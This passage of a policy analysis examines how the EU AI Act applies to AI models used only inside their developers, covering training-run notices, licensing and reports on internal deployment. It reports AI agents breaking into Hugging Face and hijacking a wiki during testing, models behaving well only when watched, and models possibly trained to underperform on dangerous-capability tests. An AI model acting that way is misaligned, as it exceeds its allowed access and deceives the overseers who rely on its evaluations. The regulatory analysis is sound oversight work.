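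| Staff in Paris only study how the model works | As above, but weaker | Articles 2(6) and 3(63) both favour the company |

Article 2(8) excludes the company's work from the Act while it is training and testing the model. Anything that happens only in San Francisco is probably outside the Act too. Sending results to Paris might bring the system under the Act through Article 2(1)(c), but the duties in Chapter V would not clearly apply. Recital 97 links those duties to the system only if the company puts it into service or makes it available on the market, and the definitions of both terms refer to the EU.

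Once the Paris staff log in, the developer is supplying a system for its own use in the EU, and Recital 97 would treat the model as placed on the market. The company could argue that the assistant is a purely internal process, but the recital's sentence on systemic risk probably defeats that argument. The company has a better chance if it can show that the assistant is used only for research. If the Paris staff also use it to fix faults in a chatbot that the company sells, the case for coverage is clearly stronger than the case against it.

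The company could avoid this argument by denying its Paris office access to the model. That office would lose some productivity, but the model and its risks would stay the same. Agents running in California can reach computers in Europe whether or not the Paris staff have access. Even the broadest plausible reading of current law would therefore leave a large part of internal deployment uncovered, including deployment by developers with no staff in the EU.

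### What the Commission has done so far

OpenAI reported the July intrusion to the AI Office and the public. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that the Act required a report in that case but may not require one in future cases. The AI Office could not yet impose fines in July, so OpenAI's report is little evidence of what the Office could have enforced.

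OpenAI later sent the Commission a report on a separate incident, in which AI agents hijacked a German wiki. TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* notes that neither OpenAI nor the Commission has explained which obligation the report was meant to fulfil. OpenAI has signed the whole Code, which requires reports of cybersecurity breaches within five days and of serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment within fifteen. Nobody had shown any measurable harm in the wiki case, so it was unclear whether either deadline applied. TNW also doubts that Article 55 covers an internal model that a company has never released. A company that reports an incident may be following the Act, keeping a promise under the Code or simply being careful, so its report doesn't prove that the law required it.

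In late August the AI Office used its new powers for the first time, sending formal requests for information under Article 91. Wright (2026), in *AI Round-Up*, dates the requests about security to 24 August, while Mondaq dates all of the requests to 29 August. Huxiu reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president responsible for technology, confirmed them on 29 August, so the Office may have sent some of them a few days earlier.

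Mondaq describes two sets of requests. One went to developers of some of the most advanced models, whose names the Commission has not published. It covered safety and security, independent outside evaluations, and how the companies monitor models once they are on the market. The other went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a sufficient summary of their training content nor taken part in the AI Office's informal talks. The second set is about copyright and transparency and does not directly concern internal use.

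Huxiu reports that the safety requests were a response to the summer's incidents. If so, the Commission asked about those incidents without having to decide whether the Act covers unreleased models, because Article 91 already applies to all the leading developers as providers of the models they sell. Questions about how a company secures its infrastructure or runs its tests may reveal a lot about internal models. But the monitoring questions, at least as Mondaq describes them, concern publicly available models. The requests are therefore weak evidence that the Commission claims power over models that a company only uses itself.

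### Who could settle the question

The main uncertainties are whether Recital 97 can extend the duties for models to internal use, whether an AI research assistant falls within Article 3(63), and how much use in Europe is enough for the Act to apply. It is also unclear when testing ends and deployment begins.

The Commission could reduce the uncertainty most quickly by revising its guidelines. Virkkunen has said that the Act covers the whole life cycle of a model, and the Commission could clarify whether that includes models it never expects to reach the market. It could give worked examples, such as an internal coding agent in an EU office. But guidelines can only interpret the Act, so a company could still challenge the Commission's reading.

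A binding answer would have to come from the EU courts. This would most likely happen if the Commission demanded information about an unreleased model, or fined a company for withholding it, and the company challenged the decision. National courts can also refer questions of interpretation to the Court of Justice, but they will rarely see a case about Chapter V because national authorities do not enforce it. A developer that wants to stay on good terms with the AI Office may provide the information voluntarily, which would leave the law unclear.

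The Parliament and the Council could remove the doubt by adding own use to the trigger for models in Article 2(1)(a) and adjusting the definition in Article 3(63) to match. They left that trigger unchanged when they amended the Act in July 2026.

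## Should companies have to announce large training runs, or get permission for them?

Training comes before internal deployment, which starts once a model works well enough for staff to rely on it. The AI Act has one duty that can apply at the training stage. Article 52 requires a provider to notify the European Commission of a model that will enter the Act's upper tier, and the notice may be due before training begins. The Act does not require companies to get permission to train. Proposals for this stage range from widening the existing notice requirement to making large training runs illegal without a licence.

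### The notice that providers already owe

Article 52(1) allows a provider two weeks to give notice, starting when the model meets the 10^25 FLOP condition or when "it becomes known that it will be met". The second trigger can bring the notice forward to the planning stage. According to Recital 112, a large run takes considerable planning, including reserving chips, so a provider can tell before training ends whether the model will cross the threshold.

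Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a provider should estimate the computation before it starts the large pre-training run. If the estimate is above 10^25 FLOP, the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks. Otherwise, it should keep track of actual and expected computation, and notify the Commission if the total is going to pass the threshold.

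The Commission considers a model's life cycle to begin with the large pre-training run, and doesn't count smaller experimental runs as part of it. Everything the provider does to the model afterwards, before or after release, belongs to the same model. A company that trains one base model and improves it for a year therefore seems to have to file only one notice, rather than one for each improved version.

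The notice should contain the estimated computation, to two significant figures, and a description of how the company estimated it. The Commission does not ask for the purpose of the model, the dates and location of the run, or the safety precautions.

A company that disputes its place in the upper tier has to disclose more. It should supply actual or forecast benchmark results, and the Commission strongly advises it to add details such as the model's architecture, data and training techniques. So the Commission may learn less about a model if its developer accepts the classification. The company's duties still apply during the dispute, and it can't get an exemption by promising safeguards, because the underlying risk would remain.

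If a provider fails to notify, the Commission can itself designate the model and fine the provider, but only if it finds out that the model exists.

The Commission may amend or withdraw its guidelines, but it had apparently done neither by the start of May 2026. Its download page, *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), at that point listed only the version of 18 July 2025. The law firm Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) dates the guidelines to 28 April 2026 in one place and 18 July 2026 in another, but the criteria it describes are those of the 2025 text, including the indicative figure of 10^23 FLOP above which a model counts as general-purpose. The July date is probably the original date with the wrong year. The Omnibus also left Articles 51 and 52 unchanged, as Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy shows.

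### Sixty days on 50,000 chips

An example shows how fast a modern run passes the threshold. The Commission accepts any reasonable method of estimating computation and describes two. One counts the hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

Here N is the number of chips, L the duration in seconds, H the peak speed of each chip in FLOP per second, and U the average share of that peak that the chips achieve. Suppose a company uses 50,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 2 × 10^15 FLOP per second, at 40% utilisation. Together they perform 4 × 10^19 FLOP per second and reach the 10^25 FLOP threshold after 250,000 seconds, or about 69 hours. After 60 days the total is about 2.1 × 10^26 FLOP, roughly 21 times the threshold.

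The other method estimates compute from the size of the model and the amount of training data. For some large language models of the standard design, the Commission approximates compute as C ≈ 6 × P × D, where P is the number of weights and D the number of tokens (fragments of text) in training. A model with a trillion weights and 35 trillion training tokens also comes to 2.1 × 10^26 FLOP. An inspector with access to the figures for both methods could check one result against the other.

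The company must also count the computation it plans to use after pre-training, including fine-tuning and the generation of private synthetic data (training examples written by a model). If it generates 100 examples and keeps ten, it counts the computation for all 100. It can leave out safety testing and failed experiments, and its estimate may be off by up to 30%. Operations count equally whatever their numerical precision. Less precise arithmetic lets the same chips do more operations per second, so a company that switches to it reaches the threshold sooner.

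The table assumes that the company settles its estimate on the day it starts the run.

| Time | Computation so far | Model meant for the EU market | Model meant only for internal use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | The two weeks for the notice begin | No clear duty |
| 69 hours | 10^25 FLOP | The model enters the upper tier | No clear duty |
| Day 14 | 4.8 × 10^25 FLOP | Last day for the notice | No clear duty |
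| Day 60 | 2.1 × 10^26 FLOP | The Commission has the estimate and the method | The Commission may know nothing |
| Release | Later training added | All duties apply, and the model goes on a public list | Never happens |

A company can obey the rule and still file after the run has used almost five times the threshold amount of compute. In practice it will have reserved its chips months earlier, so the two-week period should start earlier too. But the period starts when the company knows the run will cross the threshold, and an outsider would struggle to prove when that was.

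The European Commission considers that the upper-tier duties for a model meant for the EU market begin as soon as the model meets the condition, here on the third day. A company could reply that Article 2(8) excludes development work from the Act until release. It could even argue that this exclusion covers the duty to notify, but then Article 52's wording about knowing in advance that a model will meet the condition would have almost no effect.

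The AI Office may learn more than the notice contains, because it encourages companies to cooperate informally while they train models. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports that the Office expects its compliance dialogues with companies to intensify after August 2026. These dialogues are voluntary and most likely with companies that already want to sell in Europe.

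The duty to notify probably does not apply if the company doesn't intend to place the model on the EU market. Article 52 addresses "the relevant provider", and a company is the provider of a model only if it places the model on the market. The European Commission's *General FAQ* and help desk do not mention this limit, but the 2025 guidelines, in explaining who had to notify when the rules took effect, refer to companies training a model "with a view to placing the model on the market". This narrower wording fits the definition of a provider better.

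A company may also not have decided yet whether to sell the model. If it makes that decision only after training and testing it, the notice would presumably be due then, months after the run. A company that wanted to avoid giving early notice could leave the decision open.

Under the narrower reading, OpenAI would not have had to give notice of its research models from May and June 2026, which it never meant to release. The Office also had no formal power to ask about them until August.

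### A notice for every large run

The mildest reform would require companies to give notice of large training runs even if they do not plan to sell the model. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart, Korinek et al., 2023) proposed registration and reporting requirements so that governments could see what frontier developers were building. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI put a version of this into practice in the United States. Companies had to report planned or ongoing training runs above 10^26 FLOP, and the measures protecting the run and the model's weights, whether or not they intended to sell the model. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

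Few proposals of this kind have been written for the EU, and the most relevant recent text, an open letter of November 2026, asks for something narrower. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that three policy organisations, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, used the letter to urge EU leaders to enforce the existing rules fully. They pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and asked the EU to build the capacity to verify claims, including claims about computation. This would make the current notification requirement more reliable but would not extend it to models that nobody plans to sell.

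An EU duty to announce all large training runs would need three changes to the AI Act. Article 52 would have to apply to developers whatever their plans for the model, Article 2(8) would need an exception for the notice, and the deadline would have to fall before the run starts. Whether the EU can impose this duty on models that are not for sale is a separate legal question. The company would file its estimate of the computation, and the law could also require the expected dates, the model's purpose, the storage location of the weights, and a contact person. The AI Office would receive the notice but could not approve or refuse the run, though it could fine a company that failed to file.

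If companies had been required to announce large training runs, the Office would have known in spring 2026 that OpenAI was training large research models. The requirement would not have prevented the intrusion into Hugging Face, because a notice about computation would not cover how a company later isolates its tests. It would mainly help the Office know which models to ask about. Requiring companies to report that a model exists would also greatly reduce the circular problem Kwon and Casper describe, in which a regulator needs facts to show that it may demand facts.

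The basic notice, at least, would be little burden, because a company that reserves 50,000 chips for two months already knows the figures it would have to file. The case for this reform therefore depends on whether the Office would do anything useful with the information, not on proof that any particular run is dangerous. A single number to two significant figures would be of little use to the Office. The additional details would make the notice more useful but also more sensitive.

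### A safety plan and a waiting period

A stricter rule would require the company to file a safety plan and then wait a fixed time before starting. The plan might describe how the company will protect the weights, which tests it will run at set points during training, and what results would make it stop. If the authority objected during the waiting period, the company would have to revise the plan or challenge the objection in court.

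In the United States, a company that wants to test a new drug on people files an application with the Food and Drug Administration and may begin after 30 days unless the agency orders a halt. In 2024, California's legislature passed an AI safety bill, SB 1047, but the governor vetoed it. Before starting training, developers of the largest models would have needed a written safety protocol and the ability to shut the model down. The bill did not require a waiting period or official approval.

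The EU does not require a plan before training either, but the Code of Practice comes close. Signatories must have their general safety framework ready within four weeks of notifying the Commission of an upper-tier model. In the 60-day example, a company could therefore complete the framework halfway through the run.

The AI Act also contains a waiting period for companies that want to test certain high-risk AI systems, such as software that assesses job applicants, in real conditions before release. Under Article 60, the company must submit a plan to the national market surveillance authority and get its approval. If the authority has not answered after 30 days, the plan counts as approved, unless national law doesn't allow approval by silence. A test may last up to six months, and the company can extend it by another six if it explains why. The authority can inspect without warning, and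 after a serious incident the company must fix the problem at once or suspend the test.

EU lawmakers already accepted prior approval for some activities before release when they adopted Article 60. But the tests it covers involve members of the public, who must normally give informed consent, while a training run usually affects nobody outside the company. Supporters of a waiting period would have to show that large runs carry a comparable risk, or that the risk appears so soon after a run that its start is the last convenient time for a check.

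The 2026 incidents only partly support this argument, because they happened during testing rather than training. A plan could also cover later tests, but Anthropic believed that its models had no internet access, so a plan filed in advance would have contained the same mistake. An inspection of the test environment might have caught the misconfiguration, which officials in Brussels almost certainly would not have found by reading the plan.

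The delay need not be long if the company files early. Recital 112 assumes that companies plan large runs well ahead, so a 30-day wait could overlap with the time they need to prepare data and chips. A late change would be more expensive because chips could sit idle. At an illustrative price of $2 per chip-hour, 50,000 idle chips would cost $72 million over 30 days. The law could reduce this cost by letting one plan cover a series of similar runs, or by allowing small-scale work to continue during the wait.

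### Licences for the run, the developer or the release

Under a licensing system, a company may not proceed until the authority approves, and the authority's silence does not count as approval. Support for licensing peaked in 2023. In May, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told a US Senate hearing that a new agency should license any effort above a certain scale of capabilities and be able to take the licence away. In September, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed that an independent body license companies developing sophisticated general-purpose models, on condition that they maintained programmes for risk management, testing and incident reporting.

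Anderljung and colleagues, who included staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, had discussed the idea most fully in July. They considered requiring a government licence to deploy a frontier model widely, and possibly one to develop it. They presented licensing as a measure for the highest-risk activities, where other regulation appears inadequate, and warned that it could overburden developers if governments applied it to the models of the time. Later summaries that describe the paper simply as a call for licences omit this caution.

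The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, based its proposal in *Safe before sale* (December 2023) on the way the FDA supervises medical products from development to use. It argued for approval gates at which developers of the most advanced models would have to show that they were safe enough to go on. The central gate was entry to the market, so the proposal is closer to a licence for release than to a licence for training.

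These licences would work quite differently in practice:

| What the licence covers | What the company would file | What a refusal would mean |
|---|---|---|
| One training run | Planned computation, purpose, security measures and stopping rules | The run may not start |
| The developer | Evidence about its security, staff, internal controls and past incidents | No run above the threshold, or an end to such runs if the authority withdraws the licence |
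| Release of a model | Test results and evidence of safeguards for the finished model | The company may not sell the model, but could still use it internally |

The Commission, acting through the AI Office, would be the obvious authority to grant permission, and a company could challenge a refusal in the EU courts. EU law already requires authorisation before sale for some other products, such as medicines.

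If each training run needed its own licence, the authority would have to decide before the model existed. It would have nothing to test and would be judging the company's forecast of the model's abilities. Licensing the developer instead avoids this, because the authority can examine things that already exist, such as locks, access controls and the record of past incidents. It also suits developers that train many models, since they would not need a new decision each time. The drawback is that one refusal or mistaken withdrawal could stop all of a company's largest projects.

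A licence for release gives the authority a finished model to examine and a precise decision to make, but it comes too late for the problem that prompted the debate. Requiring one would not have stopped OpenAI from training and testing its research models, because the company was never going to apply to release them. If approval took months, the requirement could even make the problem worse by giving companies a reason to use their best models internally for longer, which is the practice that supporters of earlier supervision want authorities to see.

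There has been little support for any of these licences in the EU debate of 2025 and 2026. The open letter that Uuk describes asks the Commission to use its existing powers in order of severity, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market. It calls for sanctions after a breach and does not ask for permits beforehand.

### Is computation the right trigger?

Nearly all these proposals use the amount of computation to decide which runs they cover. The usual objection is that computation measures how expensive a model was to train rather than what it can do. The European Commission itself calls computation an imperfect proxy. When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the Californian bill, he objected that focusing on the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller specialised models might be just as dangerous.

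Progress after pre-training makes the problem harder. Suppose a company uses 8 × 10^24 FLOP for pre-training, which is below the threshold. Months later it decides to add 3 × 10^24 FLOP of reinforcement learning. This brings the total to 1.1 × 10^25, so the company must give notice, but staff may have been using the model in the meantime. Other sources of improvement are not counted. The Commission lets companies leave out exploratory research that leads to better training methods, and the total excludes computation that a model uses after deployment to work on a problem for longer.

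Distillation, in which a large model is used to train a smaller one, creates a more serious gap. When a company counts the computation used for the smaller model, the guidelines allow it to leave out the computation that trained the larger one, although it must include any used to generate private training examples. A company could train a very large model for internal use, distil it into a smaller model, and sell only the smaller one. If the smaller model's own total stayed below 10^25 FLOP, the company might not have to notify the Commission of either. If the Commission discovered the connection, it could still designate the smaller model on the basis of its capabilities, or argue that both belong to the same model, since it interprets the term broadly.

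The main answer to these objections is that no other measure is available as early as computation. A developer knows roughly how much computation it will use before training starts, but can only forecast the model's abilities. Most researchers also can't afford enough computation to fall under the rules, and an authority can check the amount used against hardware and electricity records. If the threshold only determines who must send a notice, an error in either direction does little harm. Some harmless runs would be reported unnecessarily, and some dangerous models would go unreported until another rule applied to them. Extending the notice to models that are not for sale would close most of the distillation gap, because the company would have to report the large model too.

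The answer is much weaker for a licence, because the same threshold would decide whether a company may work at all. It would delay an unremarkable model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP but not a more dangerous model below the threshold. The 10^25 threshold is also becoming less selective, since 50,000 chips pass it in under three days. The Commission can raise it or accept that a particular model is an exception. These corrections would make more sense for a licence if licences had a second, higher threshold and the lower one applied only to notices.

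A further improvement would be to require an update after an important change, such as a large increase in total computation or a test result that reveals a new dangerous ability. This would directly address progress after pre-training, but it would also leave more to the company's judgement, because the company runs the tests.

### Who could judge a run before it starts?

A regulator needs few people to read notices, but judging a plan or a licence application requires staff who understand training methods, information security and the risks of abilities that no one has yet observed. The AI Office's team of 38 has many other tasks, and it would compete for experts with the companies it supervises.

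The state of testing also makes licensing difficult. In its 2025 guidelines, the Commission acknowledged that the market for outside model evaluators was still developing and that their methods might be inconsistent at first. Without agreed tests and agreed levels of acceptable risk, a licensing authority's decisions would vary from case to case and be hard to defend in court. Companies currently set their own risk criteria under the Code.

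Supporters of licensing can reply that regulators in other fields also started with little knowledge and gained it by reviewing applications. The Commission can draw on outside experts and its scientific panel, and an authority that can refuse permission can get answers more easily. These are good reasons to expect that a licensing authority would eventually become competent, but it would have to make its first decisions before gaining that experience.

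The rule for when the Office does not answer in time is important. If silence counts as approval, as under Article 60, an overloaded Office would approve plans it had not read, and the company could cite that approval after an accident. If silence counts as refusal, an overloaded Office would stop training runs for reasons unrelated to safety. A middle course is to let the run begin after the waiting period while the Office keeps its power to intervene. This is close to requiring notice well in advance, and most of the benefit would depend on what the Office does after reading the notice.

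Another option is for the company to report at set points, for example when the computation doubles or when it finishes pre-training, instead of facing one decision before the run. The Office would then see actual test results. The guidelines already expect companies to carry out fuller risk assessments before key decisions in a model's life cycle, so reports could be due at the same points. The Office would still have to ask for those assessments, which it currently can't do for a model outside the Act.

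### Smaller companies and the established leaders

Licensing tends to favour companies that already have a licence. They have compliance departments, a record to show the authority and enough revenue to cover the cost of a delay. A new developer has none of these, and investors may hesitate to fund a run that an official could forbid. Altman's support for licences in 2023 made some critics suspect that the leading companies wanted protection from competitors, including developers who publish their models' weights.

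A high threshold protects small companies that do ordinary work, but not a new company trying to catch up with the leaders, which has to exceed the threshold to succeed. This is a particular concern in Europe, where few companies train models on that scale. The Commission partly recognized the problem in 2025, when it promised special consideration to providers that had never released a model with systemic risk, so that they could enter the market in time. The equivalent under a licensing law would be help with applications and firm deadlines for decisions.

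The objection largely fails against a notice requirement. Estimating the computation takes one formula, any reasonable method will do, and a 30% error is acceptable. The rule could even help smaller competitors a little, since they would benefit if the authority knew as much about the market leaders' unreleased models as about products on sale. The objection is stronger against a required safety plan, though weaker than against a permit. The leading developers already write such plans under the Code, so the extra work would fall mostly on newcomers and on companies that have not signed the Code.

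### Keeping the filings secret

The size and date of a training run are commercially valuable. If a competitor knew that a company was about to begin a run ten times larger than its last, it could guess when a new product was coming. Details about where the company keeps the weights could help a thief or a foreign intelligence service steal them. Filings that are more useful to the Office would therefore do more damage if they leaked.

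The Act already requires the Commission to keep such information confidential, and Article 52(6) protects trade secrets even in the public list of upper-tier models. This may be enough for a basic notice, because the figure in it would lose most of its value once the company announced the model. Safety plans are more sensitive, so the Office could inspect the most detailed security documents at the company instead of keeping copies. This would avoid creating a single archive of every leading developer's defences.

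If every notice stays confidential, nobody outside the Office can tell whether companies file them or whether anyone reads them. A model that never reaches the market would not appear on the public list either. Each year, the Office could publish the number of notices, the range of computation involved, and how many notices led it to ask further questions. Because so few companies train at this scale, it would have to group the figures broadly enough that readers could not work out which company was behind each run.

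## What would a duty to report internal deployment require?

The AI Office would learn from a notice about a training run that a large model exists, but not what the model can do or that the company's staff now rely on it to write code and run experiments. A duty to report internal deployment would require the company to describe how it uses its most capable models before or instead of releasing them, and to explain why it considers that use safe. The company could keep using the models while the authority read the report.

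The early proposals set out aims more than rules. Apollo Research's first report on internal deployment, published in April 2025, warned that a misaligned model (one with goals its developers did not intend) could corrupt the company's own research, and that a few people could accumulate power in secret. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) lists Apollo's report among the proposals for regular reports and for outside evaluation or an oversight body. *Managing Risks from Internal AI Systems* (Acharya and Delaney, 2025), from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank, recommended that the US government learn more about these systems through expanded evaluations and use intelligence to help companies defend them.

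In April 2026, IAPS published *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026), which contains a reporting template designed to satisfy California's law, New York's law and the EU's Code of Practice at once. The same month, Charnock and colleagues drew up a list of questions for developers to answer. Neither text proposes amending the AI Act, and the open letter that The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain sent in November 2026 asks the EU to enforce and verify existing duties. A European reporting duty would therefore have to take most of its content from other sources.

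### What California and New York already require

Governor Newsom signed California's SB 53 in September 2025. New York's RAISE Act followed in December, and *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) dates the act's final version to 27 March 2026. Both laws define deployment as making a model available to a third party, so a developer must publish a transparency report only when it releases a model externally. Both also impose separate duties on internal use, in nearly identical words.

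| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Internal use by a large developer of a model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP | The same, if anyone develops, deploys or operates the model at least partly in New York |
| Content | A summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | The same |
| Frequency | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule | The same |
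| Recipient | The state's Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Critical safety incidents | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Report within 72 hours, or 24 hours in the same emergencies |
| Register of developers | None | Developers file a statement and renew it every two years |
| Applies from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |

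Illinois has its own measure, SB 315. According to the Institute for Security and Technology (2026), OpenAI proposed in June that a federal law codify "recent and pending" state laws, including these three, and then override the states.

The duty is lighter than the table may suggest. The developer sends a summary, not its test results or methods, and Kwon and Casper point out that neither state has an independent way to check it. California counts a risk as catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage, so the risk of an ordinary break-in at another company would fall outside the summary. California also defines a "large" developer as one with annual revenue above $500 million, so a young company with a powerful internal model and no customers would have no duty to report.

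The EU's AI Office can't count on receiving copies from California. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), California may share incident reports with the state legislature, the governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies. The firm's list does not include foreign regulators. But a company that already writes the summary for California could send the same document to the AI Office with almost no extra work, which is the best practical argument for copying the Californian rule.

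### What would trigger a report

A computation threshold is easy to apply, but it depends on how a company made a model, not how the company uses it. The American laws require developers to review their safeguards before they use a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither law defines that word.

Delaney and colleagues would cover an internal system if it poses a higher risk than any system the same developer has released. That may be because it is more capable, has fewer safeguards, or was trained in a new way that makes its aims harder to check. A "helpful-only" version, which complies with any request, would qualify because it has fewer safeguards, even if customers could buy the ordinary version. Giving a system one more tool would not bring it into scope. The test spares companies that release their best models quickly, but because it is relative, a developer with a dangerous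 product on sale would not have to report an equally dangerous internal model, even though the internal one may have far more access to the company's computers.

Charnock and colleagues would instead cover any model that does "privileged" tasks, whether or not customers can also use it. These tasks are AI research, machine learning engineering, generating training data, evaluating models, safety research, and maintaining the core infrastructure. The definition would include a public model with permission to change the training code. But it would exclude very little within a leading AI company, because such companies now use AI for most of these tasks.

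Kwon and Casper describe a more general choice between functional and mechanical triggers. A functional trigger would depend on whether the company relies on the system's work, whether the system can reach sensitive infrastructure, or whether it runs with reduced safeguards. These are the right criteria, but a regulator would have to rely on what the company tells it. A mechanical trigger, such as a limit on the total computation spent running the model, is easier to verify and harder to game.

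Suppose the limit were 10^24 FLOP. A company running the model on 5,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 2 × 10^15 FLOP per second and 25% utilisation, would reach it in less than five days. A team trying the model out on 50 such chips would need more than a year. The limit therefore separates heavy use from light use quite well, but a single agent with access to the model's weights could do great damage long before using that much computation.

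Test results could also trigger the duty to report. Kwon and Casper mention sophisticated deception, autonomous operation beyond set limits, and advanced biological or chemical skill. This would give the company a reason to train its models to do badly on those tests, or to run the tests late.

The most workable option for the EU is probably to use the existing threshold to decide which models count and to make the report due when internal use starts, since a company knows the day it gives staff access. This would leave a serious gap, because a company could argue that a model under test is not yet in use. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while the company was testing them. Routine reports can reasonably wait until staff start to rely on a model, but the duty to report incidents would have to cover tests as well.

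### What the company would report

Delaney and colleagues want the company to submit a safety case, meaning a structured argument, with evidence, that the system is acceptably safe. It would address two threats, a model that does harm on its own initiative and an employee who misuses or steals one. For each, the company would answer three questions, with evidence of the following kinds:

| Question | Harm by the model itself | Harm by an insider |
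|---|---|---|
| Means: could they do it? | Scores on research, coding and hacking tests; the share of the company's real engineering tasks the model completes; its ability to hide its reasoning | How much the model adds to what public models offer; how well it resists attempts to get round its safeguards |
| Motive: would they want to? | Experiments that offer the model an apparently unwatched chance to misbehave; logs of cheating and other misconduct | Vetting of staff; records of security violations |
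| Opportunity: would they get the chance? | The model's permissions; monitoring; attempts to defeat that monitoring | Number of people at each level of access; logging; defences against manipulation of staff |

The distinction matters because the three kinds of reassurance weaken at different rates. An argument that the model lacks the skill to do harm will fail first, as models improve. An argument that it lacks the opportunity depends on controls that can break, as they did at OpenAI and Anthropic, so it is strongest when someone regularly tries to defeat them. Delaney and colleagues expect motive to matter most in the long run, but it is the hardest to measure, since models sometimes behave well only because they are being watched. An authority that received all three arguments would at least see which one the company was relying on.

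Charnock and colleagues cover similar ground under the headings of capabilities, usage, safety mitigations and governance. They pick out four questions that would yield the most for the least trouble:

- What worrying behaviour does the company monitor, and how would it respond?
- How far do its internal models exceed its public ones in relevant fields?
- What safeguards are in place?
- What share of the changes to its training process does a human expert review, and how?

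The last question is the most useful of the four because its answer is a number the authority can track over time. If AI agents and staff make 10,000 changes a month and experts review 30% of them, 7,000 go in without expert review. A fall from 30% to 10% would be a clear warning, even if the company's description of its safeguards stayed the same. The American summaries leave out the evidence behind the company's claims. Delaney and colleagues want a technical annex that sets out the full method of each evaluation, and Kwon and Casper list the underlying evaluation data among possible additions to California's model.

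Delaney and colleagues would require a company to prove only that internal use adds no meaningfully greater risk than AI systems and other tools already available to the public. This sensibly limits the paperwork, but it also loosens the standard whenever a competitor releases something dangerous. Charnock and colleagues worry about a similar effect in corporate governance, where a developer could justify its own rules by pointing to a rival's weaker ones. An EU duty could avoid this problem by requiring companies to report the absolute level of risk as well as the comparison.

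Mandatory reports may also discourage companies from examining themselves too closely, since they would have to disclose whatever they found. The report template can partly address this by requiring companies to explain why any kind of evidence they leave out would be uninformative, and to present the strongest arguments against their own conclusions. The report would then show when a company had not run a test.

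Delaney and colleagues argue that the threshold for recording misbehaviour should be low, so that reports include attempts at unauthorised action that did no harm. A rule limited to what the AI Act defines as serious incidents would have missed the warning that OpenAI staff had about six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face.

### How often, when the system changes every week

Staff can change an internal system every day, so any report may soon be out of date. A fixed reporting schedule is simple to enforce but slow, while reports tied to changes are quicker but let the company decide which changes count. Both of the 2026 texts combine the two. Charnock and colleagues propose a report after any significant change in internal use or every 90 days, whichever comes sooner. Delaney and colleagues define the change more precisely. Under their proposal, the company must ask whether any part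 of its last safety case no longer holds, because the means, motive or opportunity for harm has grown or because an unforeseen incident has occurred. If so, it has 14 days to send an update, which can cover only the factors that changed if most of the argument still holds.

The quarterly report is then meant to catch small changes that add up. Suppose weekly retraining improves a model's score on a test of research skill by 2% each time. No single week's gain looks significant, but after 13 weeks the score is 29% higher. The report would show this increase only if the company compared the model with the version in its last full assessment, not with last week's version, so the law would have to specify that comparison.

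Most quarterly reports could be short. Where little has changed, the company would confirm its earlier argument and update a few figures, such as the number of people with access. It could refer to recent evaluations instead of repeating them, and where several similar variants are in use, it could report on the riskiest and explain why the argument extends to the rest. Charnock and colleagues would still require it to report any new privileged use, even if it thinks its old safety case covers that use, and this exception seems right. They expect most of the cost to come at the start, when the company must draw up an inventory of its internal models. Later reports should be fairly cheap for developers that already publish long system cards.

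A company in a hurry can undermine event-based reporting by rushing the reports or calling a change insignificant. As a safeguard, Kwon and Casper suggest that companies continuously log every modification, evaluation and incident in a form that an auditor could inspect later. Nobody would have to read the logs as they came in, but they would contain evidence of any major change the company had ignored.

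### Who would read the reports

In the EU, the AI Office would receive the reports. Its 38-person supervision team could probably read them all. If ten developers each filed four quarterly reports and six updates a year, the Office would receive 100 documents, or about two a week. Checking them would be harder, because a safety case may rest on dozens of technical evaluations and reviewers have to notice when a crucial one is missing.

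The objection that nobody will read the reports is therefore partly wrong, but there is a real danger that officials will read them and do nothing. One option Kwon and Casper list is a fixed escalation procedure that applies once a company reports a certain capability or level of risk. For example, if a company reported that an internal model could break into well-defended networks, the Office might have to meet with the company within a week. Without such a rule, a troubling report might serve only as later evidence that the authority knew about the risk.

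Reading a report also isn't enough to establish whether it is true. Charnock and colleagues concede that a developer could understate its risks if no outsider can examine the model. They think the incentive to mislead is weak, because a written record could be used against the company later. But this deters a company only if the facts are likely to come out, and facts about internal models rarely do.

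Outside testing is a better answer, and it has precedents. David Rein of METR spent three weeks trying to defeat some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its internal agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. According to Charnock and colleagues, METR also carried out a joint risk assessment in 2026, for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let it examine the best models they use internally. Both exercises depended on the companies' consent. The AI Office can already order an evaluation of a model under Article 92, and it could use companies' reports to decide where to use that power, provided the law also covered internal models.

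Employees are the other check on compliance, and Kwon and Casper consider whistleblower protection essential because insiders may be the only reliable source of information about a violation. California requires large developers to provide an anonymous channel for concerns and to update the person who raised one monthly on the investigation, though its protection covers only staff who work on the risk of critical safety incidents. New York has no equivalent. Kwon and Casper also list possible penalties: fines scaled to revenue, limits on external release until the company complies, and personal liability for executives who knowingly misrepresent their internal systems.

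### Keeping the reports from leaking

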